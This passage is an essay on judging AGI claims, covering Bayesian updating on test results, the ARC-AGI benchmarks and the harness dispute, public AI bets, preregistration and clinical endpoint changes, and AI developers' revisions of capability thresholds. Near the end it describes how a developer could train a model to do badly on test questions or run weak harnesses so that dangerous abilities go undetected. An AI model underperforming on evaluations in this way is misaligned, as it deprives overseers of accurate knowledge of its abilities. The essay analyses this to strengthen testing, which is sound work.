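| Starting probability of G | V starts at 30% | V starts at 70% | V starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
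| 1% | G 2%, V 2% | G 5%, V 12% | G 12%, V 34% |
| 10% | G 22%, V 8% | G 38%, V 32% | G 60%, V 64% |
| 50% | G 72%, V 22% | G 85%, V 61% | G 93%, V 86% |

G rises and V falls in every cell. The direction of both changes depends only on the pass rates: a general system passes more often than one that isn't general, and a system that isn't general passes an invalid test more often than a valid one. An observer who accepts those two comparisons must raise G and lower V, whatever they believed at the start, unless they were already certain. For example, a philosopher who holds that no computer could be intelligent gives G a probability of zero, so a pass can't change their view of G, and they can't cite a fail as evidence either.

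The final figures for G range from 2% to 93%, so a person who still thinks after a pass that the system is very unlikely to be general may have reasoned well from a low starting point. An accuser has to know that starting point to show that the person evaded the evidence. Someone who went from 1% to 5% has updated correctly, while someone who stayed at 10% has not, even though the second person is less sceptical. Further evidence can bring their estimates closer together. Three independent passes, each on a new test with a 70% chance of being valid, would take an observer from 1% to about 63%.

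The pass rates also affect the answer. If a system without general ability could pass even a valid test 20% of the time instead of 2%, a pass would raise the probability of G from 10% to 26% instead of 38%. But the pass rates are much easier to check than anyone's starting opinion about G. Researchers can give the test to systems that everyone agrees are narrow, or train a model only on similar questions and see how well it does.

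Mayo would centre the argument on such checks. She distinguishes between having positive grounds to blame an auxiliary and having too little evidence to rule out an error in it. She thinks an unexpected result often supports only the second, and that Dorling claims far too much in giving the auxiliary a probability of 0.3%. Applied to AI, her approach implies that a pass doesn't count against the sceptic's view until a serious attempt has failed to show that a narrow system could pass the test. The sceptic, in turn, needs evidence of a particular fault before declaring the test invalid. Until one of these conditions is met, the right conclusion is that nobody knows where the error lies.

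A Bayesian would answer that this throws information away, since even a test that nobody has checked can raise a reasonable observer's probability for G from 10% to 38%. That may be enough to act on if a mistake in one direction would be much worse than a mistake in the other. But it depends on a prior for G that the observer can't really defend, and Mayo's approach doesn't need a prior. Both approaches favour checking the test before anyone knows which systems will pass it, when neither side can tell whom the answer will help.

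## What happened to AGI tests and bets set out in advance

Few people commit to a test of AI before they know which systems will pass it. The designers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks have done so for longer than most, publishing definitions, pass marks and forecasts since 2019. AI systems have reached very high scores on all three versions, and a fourth is due in early 2027. A few people have also bet on AI under written terms, and two of those bets have gone far enough to judge.

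### What Chollet set out to measure

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet argued that AI researchers had confused intelligence with the skills it produces. A program can play chess well because its programmers supplied the skill, or because it practised far more than any person could. According to Pfister and Jud's *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he thought this confusion helped explain why people kept discounting machines' successes.

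His own definition, efficiency in acquiring new skills, takes into account what a system already knew, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. To measure this, he needed tasks that nobody could prepare for. Each of his puzzles usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by mirroring it. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right. The puzzles require only knowledge that small children have, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

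Chollet offered the test as evidence of intelligence, not as a definition of it. He suggested that a program that solved its puzzles at human level could learn a wide range of other tasks from a handful of examples, including tasks that normally need human reasoning. But he warned in the same paper that nobody had established the test's validity and that its puzzles might be too few and too similar.

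### The o3 result

Language models did poorly on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He added that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI", a point he said ARC Prize had repeated dozens of times that year.

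The dates mostly support him. Two weeks before the o3 result, ARC Prize (2024) had published a report on that year's competition that described flaws in ARC-AGI-1, and it had been working on a replacement since 2022. It also had evidence that narrow programs, which like Deep Blue could do little beyond the task they were built for, could score well. ARC Prize noted that brute-force search could have solved up to half the puzzles years earlier, and that a combination of cheap competition entries now scored 81%.

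ARC Prize also expected o3 to score below 30% on the next version of its test, even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3%. The released model differed from the one ARC Prize had tried, so the result is not an exact test of the forecast, but it fits ARC Prize's view that o3's success would not carry over easily.

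Chollet's 2019 hypothesis fared less well. It implied that a system with a human-level score on the puzzles would be broadly flexible. o3 reached such a score, but Chollet denied that it was very flexible. He could reply that o3 was far from human level in efficiency. ARC Prize now puts the cost of the 87.5% run at about $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5. Efficiency had been part of his definition since 2019, so this reply is not ad hoc. But he had not said in advance how much a run could cost and still count as human level.

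Pfister and Jud gave a different reason for denying that o3 was AGI. They argued that every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can be solved by combining operations from a small, fixed stock and checking each combination against the example pairs before answering. A system with enough computing power can therefore try huge numbers of combinations. Most problems in the physical world come with neither a fixed stock of operations nor such a check. Pfister and Jud thought this kind of trial and error explained o3's score. Chollet agreed that o3 wasn't AGI, but he thought it was building new programs for unfamiliar puzzles, which he counted as real adaptation. He admitted that he could only speculate about how o3 worked.

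### ARC-AGI-2 and the forecast about engineering

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles harder. People took about 300 seconds on average to solve one, up from 30 seconds for the first version. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. In its January 2026 report on the competition, ARC Prize said that better engineering could now close most of the accuracy gap, but that closing the efficiency gap still required fundamental science and new ideas.

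Commercial models improved first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone and 54% inside software that repeatedly refined its answers, and by March 2026 The Decoder described both early versions as effectively saturated. Competition entries took longer because they had to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% and four teams passed the 85% mark that ARC Prize had set for its Grand Prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports the winning score.

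ARC Prize was right about accuracy but may have been wrong about efficiency. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four graphics processors and a twelve-hour limit. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. However, the system relies on a freely available language model, and that model's developer could have made a scientific advance in training it.

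By the time ARC-AGI-2 fell, ARC Prize had independent reasons to distrust it. The foundation found that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the numbering or the benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could produce this familiarity. A model generates millions of similar puzzles, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning, until few puzzles are really new to it. Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing" in a Fast Company interview quoted on the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*.

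Very small networks are even clearer evidence that ARC-AGI doesn't measure breadth. In 2025, a network with 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. That was nine times the score of GPT-4o, which can write software and hold a conversation, while the small network could only solve these puzzles. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, has since reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

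### ARC-AGI-3 and its written pass mark

ARC Prize changed the format for the third version of its test, launched on 25 March 2026. The system being tested plays unfamiliar games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, without being told the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and win in as few moves as it can. This answers part of Pfister and Jud's complaint, because each time the system checks a guess, it uses up a move.

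The scoring compares the system with people who were also playing for the first time:

> Score for a level = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², with the ratio capped at 1.15

A system that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Under ARC Prize's published pass mark, a system beats the benchmark when its average efficiency across all the private games, which it has never seen, matches or exceeds human efficiency. At launch, the best commercial model scored 0.5%.

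Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% by July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal reports 100% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra with an adapter. The pass mark as written remains unmet, because it covers all the private games and ARC Prize reserves 55 of those for its competition. The best competition entry scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 Grand Prize for this version is unclaimed.

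Chollet had expected ARC-AGI-3 to fall as its predecessor had, though with more difficulty and expense. A commenter on the forum thread predicted that models would score highly, that enthusiasts would call it proof of AGI, that Chollet would say companies had gamed the test, and that he would then release ARC-AGI-4. Most of this came true, but ARC Prize's response to Astra was more generous than the commenter expected. According to R&D World, ARC Prize called the result a step-function change in the abilities of leading models. It did not treat the score as proof of AGI because the games are bounded and deterministic (the same move in the same situation always has the same effect), whereas real tasks are open-ended.

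ARC Prize deliberately designed the test with that limitation, so it did not discover it after the pass. But it had intended its official leaderboard to help the public judge how close models were to human-level general intelligence. Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that a collection of tricky games was one way to show that AI was not yet as smart as people. Anyone who took scores below 1% as evidence that AGI was distant has to take 99.9% as evidence that it is nearer, even if the games leave out a great deal. ARC Prize partly accepted this when it praised Astra, but it has not said how much nearer AGI now is.

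### The harness dispute

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about what was being tested, not about how the models had played. In March, ARC Prize wrote that its official leaderboard "will not use a harness". Every model received the same short prompt and no tools. ARC Prize was worried about software that people had built for these particular games. In its trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize argued that a score obtained with such software partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it.

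In July, OpenAI examined its models' low scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that ARC Prize's setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, as it does in its products. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

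OpenAI had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest. Nobody would test how fast a person learns a game by erasing their thoughts after each move. ARC Prize also had a reasonable concern. Scores are easier to compare when every company's model takes the test in the same way, and the companies being tested design the adapters themselves. According to Noqta, Chollet later favored prohibiting harnesses made to solve the benchmark but permitting general settings that every customer can use.

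ARC Prize's policy is now to report the two kinds of result separately because, it says, the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The table shows how much the results differ.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
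| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The estimate for Sol comes from OpenAI's launch material, as quoted by the forum commenter intenex, who complained that the same material compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. Those scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. Astra leads Sol by about 55 points when both use the standard harness and by about 70 when both use an adapter, so most of the improvement still came from the model.

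By allowing adapters, ARC Prize accepted a harness it had excluded in March, but this looks more like clarifying the criterion than lowering it. The March rule's stated purpose was to exclude systems specially prepared for the benchmark, and an adapter contains nothing about the games. ARC Prize had also predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside the companies' own systems. The argument for the change was public five weeks before Astra's result, and anyone who prefers the original rule can still use the standard score.

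ARC Prize has been less careful with some of its other rules. Its policy caps the cost of a single run on the semi-private games at $10,000, but it published Astra results that cost $26,098 and $18,817. In 2024, a limit of the same size kept o3's 87.5% off the main leaderboard. ARC Prize's descriptions of the games also conflict. In March it called the public games materially easier than the private ones, but its current policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. This matters because ARC Prize compares the two sets of scores to detect whether a model has been trained on the test.

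### When no easy tasks are left

Chollet has held throughout the changes in benchmarks that AGI arrives when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. He had published this criterion by December 2024, before ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came out, so introducing those benchmarks did not in itself move the goalposts.

The criterion's weak point is the word "easy". ARC Prize included a game in ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two of the ten people who tried it could finish it. A game that only one person in five can finish would still have about a 62% chance of meeting that requirement. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group, but OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness may therefore already be better than a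 typical person would score, although the two figures come from different sets of games.

The human baseline is also more demanding than "regular humans" suggests. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it, leaving out those who gave up, and takes the upper-median performer, such as the third best of five. This is still a sensible way to measure how efficiently a capable person can play.

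The criterion is more informative when treated as a matter of degree. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3's result, ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months before a model came close to a perfect score with an adapter. The tests also became harder to make. For the third version, ARC Prize set up a game studio, tried 414 candidate games on 486 people and kept 135. If tests that are easy for people take more work to build each time and last for less time, the gap Chollet described is closing. ARC Prize could make the criterion testable by announcing how long its designers will search, and with what budget, before conceding that they have found nothing.

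The next version will show whether the criterion stays the same. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and aim it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. In January 2026, the foundation had already named innovation as something machines lacked and called machines that could adapt efficiently enough to shift paradigms "science fiction", so the aim was not a reaction to Astra. But very few people ever shift a paradigm. If ARC-AGI-4 requires small inventions of the kind most people make, such as finding a new use for a tool, it fits Chollet's criterion. If most people would fail it, ARC Prize will have raised the standard from ordinary to exceptional human ability, and it should say so before any model takes the test.

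### Three bets with written terms

Both sides of a bet agree to a deadline and one of them will lose, so people scrutinize its wording more than a benchmark's. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his midterm exams and graded it a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029.

Two months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and got an A. Some readers suspected that it had seen the answers, because Caplan had posted them online. He tried a newer exam that could not have been in its training data, and GPT-4 got an A on that too. Caplan, who had a reputation for winning his public bets, said that he now expected to lose this one. He accepted the result and changed his view of AI, rather than dismissing economics exams as a poor test of understanding. He had not offered the exams as a criterion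 for AGI, so his concession leaves the question of AGI open.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the second bet in June 2022 with a commenter called Vitor. They disagreed about whether image generators would soon combine objects and their properties correctly. Alexander wrote five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. He would win if, by June 2025, the best model could get at least three of the five scenes right in every detail, with ten tries at each.

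In September 2022 Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had already won him the bet. Readers objected that several details were wrong, a team of professional raters agreed with them, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 he tried again with OpenAI's newer image generator, and the writer Gwern Branwen, whom both sides had named as judge at the start, ruled that he had won. The phrase "correct in every particular" had seemed clear until people had to apply it to actual images. In this case the optimist read the terms generously, and others could use the written terms to correct him without changing the bet.

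The third bet is still open and comes closest to a test of AGI. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on their ten tasks at the end of 2024, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Seven of the tasks are to:

- follow a new film and summarise it accurately
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
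- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, each with little or no human involvement. AI can fail only two of the ten tasks, so Brundage can't win unless it does at least one of these three. Forrester's complaint that the bar is too high fits these three much better than the other seven, which an educated person might attempt, though few could do all of them.

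Recent results are relevant to several tasks but don't settle them. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models can learn unfamiliar games quickly, but those games are small and turn-based, while the task covers "almost any new video game". The task about scientific discovery is harder to judge. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. Such a proof is surely of the calibre Marcus had in mind, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and a person took part. Whether it qualifies depends on how much human involvement counts as "little" and whether a proof is a scientific discovery.

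Marcus and Brundage still have a year to settle those questions, and they could do so before they know which answer will decide the bet. Agreeing now on how much help a person may give would clarify the terms. If they wait until someone needs only one more task to win, each will have a reason to prefer the reading that favours him.

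## What scientific preregistration allows researchers to change

Like Marcus and Brundage, scientists who publish their plans in advance often need to clarify or change them, and they have argued for years about which changes are acceptable. Medical researchers have some of the most detailed rules, because doctors rely on trials to choose treatments.

### What preregistration is for

Preregistration means publishing a hypothesis, a test and a decision rule before anyone knows the results. Researchers usually post the plan to an independent registry, which dates and preserves it. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) says the purpose is to separate predictions from "postdictions", explanations built from data researchers have already seen. It argues that science needs both, but that readers should know which is which.

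In one of their examples, a researcher predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes and finds that one improved. Hindsight makes it easy to believe that this outcome was the important one all along. Measuring five outcomes also creates five opportunities for a false positive, the problem Kish described. Naming one outcome beforehand reduces these to one.

A good preregistration plan specifies how many people to study, whom to exclude, which statistical test to use and what result would count against the hypothesis. Researchers then have to report every analysis they planned. Otherwise, a laboratory could preregister 20 experiments on effects that don't exist, follow each plan exactly and still mislead readers by publishing only the one that appeared to find an effect.

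Some evidence suggests that preregistration works. Daniel Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency*, cites a comparison of trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before researchers had to register their main outcome, 17 of 30 trials (57%) had a statistically significant result. Afterwards, 2 of 25 (8%) did, though Lakens points out that this is only a correlation.

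Nosek and his co-authors allow many changes if researchers make them before seeing the outcomes. They imagine a scientist who planned to test 100 infants, could recruit only 60, and found that some fell asleep. If she hasn't looked at the results, she can exclude the sleeping babies and record the change without weakening the test. In *Update your preregistration*, the registry PsychArchives tells researchers in this position to file a new dated version, and it keeps the old one on record.

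Researchers can also plan for problems that only the data will reveal. They can write a decision tree in which, for example, they use one statistical test if the data have a certain distribution and another if they don't. Or they can scramble some of the data so they can look for faults without learning the result.

### Lakens on departures from the plan

Some problems appear only after researchers have seen the results. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) lists five reasons to depart from a plan: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violated assumptions and the failure of an auxiliary hypothesis. Lakens proposes judging each change by how it affects the severity of the test, roughly in Mayo's sense, and the validity of the inference, meaning how close the conclusion is likely to be to the truth. A change can improve one while harming the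 other.

Suppose some participants in a study were too drunk to respond sensibly, and the researchers forgot to mention drunkenness in their preregistered plan. Excluding those participants improves the test by making it more severe, and the researchers' colleagues would mostly agree. That assumes the researchers didn't try several definitions of "too drunk" and choose the one that gave the best result.

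One change that ruins a preregistered test is switching it from two-sided to one-sided after seeing the result. A two-sided test looks for an effect in either direction, and a one-sided test looks in only one. Researchers often count a result as a success if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect, is below 0.05. Suppose a researcher plans a two-sided test and gets a p-value of 0.08. She then decides that she only ever expected an effect in the direction she found, switches to a one-sided test and reports 0.04. If she would do this whenever the first test narrowly failed, her chance of a false positive rises from 5% to 10%. The switch also doesn't improve the test's validity, because her only reason for it was the result.

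Many cases fall in between. If researchers discard a day's data because they discover that an instrument was faulty, their conclusion becomes more valid. But the test becomes less severe if they looked for faults only because the first result disappointed them, since they would have missed a similar fault after a welcome result. The same problem arises when a critic searches for leaked questions only after an AI system passes. Lakens accepts that greater validity can justify some loss of severity, provided researchers report the change and assess its effect.

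Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, objects that allowing even well-meant changes defeats the purpose. He considers a researcher who plans to use Student's t-test, which compares two averages on the assumption that both groups vary equally. When the data violate that assumption, she switches to Welch's t-test, which doesn't need it. Over many repetitions of the study she would sometimes use one test and sometimes the other, and new samples would create new reasons to switch. The chance of a false positive depends on the number of tests, k, and the false positive rate of each, α:

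> Chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − α)^k

If researchers run three independent tests at the 5% significance level and there is no real effect, they have a 14% chance of getting at least one false positive. If their plan lets them adapt to whatever they find, nobody knows how many tests they could have run, so nobody can calculate that chance. Rubin concludes that readers can judge how severely a hypothesis was tested no better with a flexible plan than with no plan.

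This conclusion is too strong. The formula assumes independent tests, but two t-tests on the same data usually agree, so switching between them adds little risk. Rubin shows that readers can't calculate an exact error rate, but those who have the plan can still run the original test and check whether it supports the study's conclusion.

His figures on how often researchers depart from their plans are more worrying. Between 59% and 93% of preregistered psychology studies did so at least once, depending on the survey, and the average across five fields was about three-quarters. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) adds that most departures in psychology go unreported or are reported unsystematically. A public plan at least lets outsiders discover them. For example, *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the analyses in a paper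 about honesty pledges did not match its preregistrations.

### Who may change a clinical trial's endpoint

A clinical trial's primary endpoint is the measured outcome that matters most in judging the treatment. In *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, Evans (2007) accepts that new information, such as results from another trial or a better way to measure the disease, can justify changing the primary endpoint during a trial. But he warns that a change can compromise the trial's integrity. That risk depends largely on who decides and whether they have seen unblinded data, which show how patients on each treatment are doing.

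The CAPRICORN trial tested the drug carvedilol in patients with weakened hearts after a heart attack, and its primary endpoint was death from any cause. While the trial was running, its monitoring board analyzed the data without seeing who was taking the drug, and found that fewer patients were dying than the researchers had predicted. This meant the trial was too small to give a clear answer. A separate steering committee then added a second primary endpoint, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart problems. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, uses the researchers' account of this change as a model.

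The committee also kept the original endpoint, deaths alone, and made both endpoints harder to meet. According to *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, the committee split the usual 0.05 limit, requiring a p-value below 0.045 on the new endpoint or below 0.005 on the original. This kept the total chance of a false positive within 5%. A p-value of 0.03 on deaths alone would have been a success under the original plan but a failure under the new one, so the change could have hurt the drug's supporters as well as helped them.

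The same review describes a leukaemia trial that changed its primary endpoint from complete remission to the time until the disease progressed. The stated reason was that patients on one of the two drugs had a significantly lower response rate. The new endpoint may have been medically sensible, but the researchers chose it after comparing the treatments, and readers can't tell whether they would have chosen it if the results had been reversed.

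Critics can object to a change of endpoint even when the people deciding on it are blinded. In January 2018, eleven months before the expected end of the seven-year ISCHEMIA heart trial, its organisers expanded the primary endpoint from two kinds of event to five. The 2012 protocol had allowed an independent panel to do this if events were rarer than expected across all patients combined. But *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* reports that the full protocol appeared on the public registry only a month after the change. The critics would have preferred a longer follow-up, which would have kept the original question, and they cite evidence that changes of endpoint often seem to favour the treatment. Publishing the full protocol earlier would have answered part of their complaint.

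The safest reason for a change comes from outside the trial. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* defines such a change as one that no data from the trial have influenced, and gives COVID-19 as a field where scientists changed their minds about what to measure. The CONSORT guide has an example of a changed threshold. Researchers planning eczema trials had assumed that patients would need to improve by 3 points on a symptom scale for the difference to matter. New research, unrelated to their own results, suggested that a smaller improvement mattered, so they lowered the figure to 2.5. Detecting a smaller difference takes more patients, so they had to raise their recruitment target from 200 to 303.

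### How often trials switch outcomes without notice

Under the CONSORT standards, researchers should report and explain important changes made after a trial began, including any outcomes they had not planned. To check whether researchers did this in five leading medical journals that had endorsed the standards, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared published trials with their registry entries or protocols. They found misreported outcomes in 58 trials. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that, across 67 trials, researchers left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 others without disclosing the change, or more than five of each per trial.

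These totals include secondary outcomes, so they don't show how often researchers switched the main outcome used to judge whether a treatment worked. Not every omission hides an unwelcome result, either. But the trials appeared in journals that had publicly committed to preventing undisclosed changes, so for a disclosure rule to work, someone evidently has to check the published results against the plan.

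### Should a Bayesian care about preregistration?

Some critics think readers can evaluate a result without knowing when the researchers planned the test. Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that a good theory determines which comparisons researchers should make, so the statistical worries behind preregistration become irrelevant. Rubin makes a related argument using Karl Popper's measure of severity:

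> Severity = P(e | h and b) ÷ P(e | b)

Here e is the result, h is the hypothesis, and b is the background knowledge that scientists accept for the test. The formula doesn't include when a researcher thought of h or how many other tests they tried. Rubin suggests that preregistration may be equally unnecessary for Bayesian measures of severity, as long as researchers state their priors openly.

Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on rival hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio. Mayo, in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), quotes Rosenkrantz's 1977 remark that this implies "the irrelevance of predesignation". She disagrees that predesignation is irrelevant, and one of her examples is a researcher who keeps adding participants until the result is significant. With five equally spaced checks, the chance of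 a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Mayo thinks this weakens the evidence, while followers of the likelihood principle think the data provide the same evidence whether or not the researcher had planned to stop there.

A Bayesian can still resist a hypothesis made up to fit the data by giving it a low prior, as Howson did with a theory whose author filled in a number after seeing the result. Mayo would instead adjust the error rate to account for the researcher's freedom to fit the hypothesis to the data.

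The Bayesian correction requires knowing what the researcher could have claimed and which results they left out. If a researcher ran 20 studies and published one, a Bayesian who treats it as the only study will reach a badly wrong conclusion. A preregistration that lists all 20 shows readers that 19 went unpublished.

The argument therefore repeats the older one about prediction and accommodation. Nosek and his co-authors come close to strong predictivism when they say that preregistration can, in principle, draw a "bright line" between predictions and postdictions. On that view, an analysis on the postdiction side can't test a hypothesis, however good the reasons for it. Lakens takes the weak view, writing that preregistration "does not make a study better or worse" but lets readers judge how severe the test was. Rubin and Szollosi are closer to Keynes, who would look only at the reasons.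 Rubin warns that a lucky preregistered guess can earn undeserved credit.

Mayo agrees with weak predictivists that timing isn't important in itself, but she thinks a procedure's error rate matters even to a reader who can see everything the researcher did.

The critics' argument works only where a theory determines how it should be tested. Lakens agrees that preregistration would add nothing in that case, but says such theories are rare. No theory of intelligence determines which tasks an AI system must fail to count as safe, or what score is too high. Richard Royall thought error rates were irrelevant to interpreting finished experiments but relevant to planning new ones. A developer that sets a capability threshold is planning a test, so error rates are relevant even on Royall's view.

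### What carries over to AI thresholds

Like scientists who preregister a study, AI developers can easily publish a dated version of each AGI threshold, with its tests and harness, and keep every earlier version. *Multi-Stage Registration* proposes that scientists also record when and why they make each change, because otherwise readers have to trust that the change came before the analysis. A dated log would likewise show whether a threshold was changed before the test results were analyzed.

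The rule about independent reasons also applies to thresholds for AI models. Research showing that a weaker model can do more harm than experts had thought would justify lowering a threshold, as new research on eczema justified lowering the 3-point figure. A new model reaching the threshold would not, by itself, justify raising it.

Blinding is harder in a capability test because there is no second group to hide the result in. CAPRICORN's board could count deaths in both groups together without learning whether the drug worked. Staff who use a model every day also have a fair idea of what it can do before any formal test. A developer could let outsiders who haven't seen the scores decide on the change, or settle it before training the model. Nosek and his co-authors recommend that researchers who are exploring data split it, use one part to develop their ideas and keep the other sealed until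 they have fixed the analysis. A developer could similarly revise a faulty test using half of the questions and then apply it to the sealed half.

Reporting results under both the old and new rules is easier in AI than in medicine. A medical trial may need years of observation to measure an extra endpoint, but an AI developer can usually run a saved model on both versions of a test within days.

The main difference between drug trials and AI tests is the developer's incentives. A drug company tests its own product, but it needs the trial to detect a benefit if it wants to sell the drug. A careless trial tends to miss real effects, so the company has a reason to run it well. An AI developer often tests its own model too, but if the model passes, the developer has to add safeguards or delay the release, so a careless test saves it money. Lakens notes that researchers who want to find no effect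 can do so by making a test less able to detect a real one.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A careful test would detect the ability 90% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. If the test doesn't detect the ability, the observer's estimate should drop to about 10%. If a poor harness cuts the detection rate to 40%, the same result should lower the estimate only to about 39%. The developer can report "below the threshold" in both cases without changing its policy. To prevent this, the plan would have to specify how hard the testers must try, including the harness, the number of attempts and the time they spend.

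A developer can also redesign the model to suit the test, which doctors can't do with patients in a clinical trial. It could train the model to do badly on the test questions while leaving the underlying ability mostly intact. Scientists who doubt a published result can often repeat the study, but outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access.

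## How AI companies have changed their capability thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised the safety policies they first published in 2023 and 2024. Each version is dated, so readers can compare a change with what the company knew about its models at the time. Anthropic has the most complete record. It revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ends with a changelog that gives reasons for the changes. For five of the eight revisions, Anthropic also published a copy with the changes marked.

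A developer can make its policy stricter or looser without changing a capability threshold, by changing how it tests for the ability or which safeguards it must add once a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic has changed its thresholds, tests and required safeguards, sometimes in the same revision.

### Version 2.0 and the departures Anthropic admitted

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company's models at the time ran under ASL-2. A model with certain abilities would need ASL-3, which required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). One of these abilities was autonomous replication and adaptation, which is roughly the ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there.

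In October 2024, with version 2.0, Anthropic turned that threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more tests and faster preparation, but not an automatic upgrade. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered. The change loosened the policy, though the same revision tightened it elsewhere by adding a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

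Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It thought that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In preregistration terms, Anthropic kept the hypothesis but gave up the fixed test. Such a change can make the assessment stricter or more lenient. A model can no longer be judged below a threshold just because it failed a weak test, but the result depends much more on who judges the argument.

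Other rules became less specific. Anthropic dropped its requirements to use 1% of a model's computing for elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability) and to keep a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because its teams had been putting the frequency of tests ahead of their quality to meet the shorter deadline.

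With the new version, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the old one:

- It had finished its most recent evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to amend the policy first.
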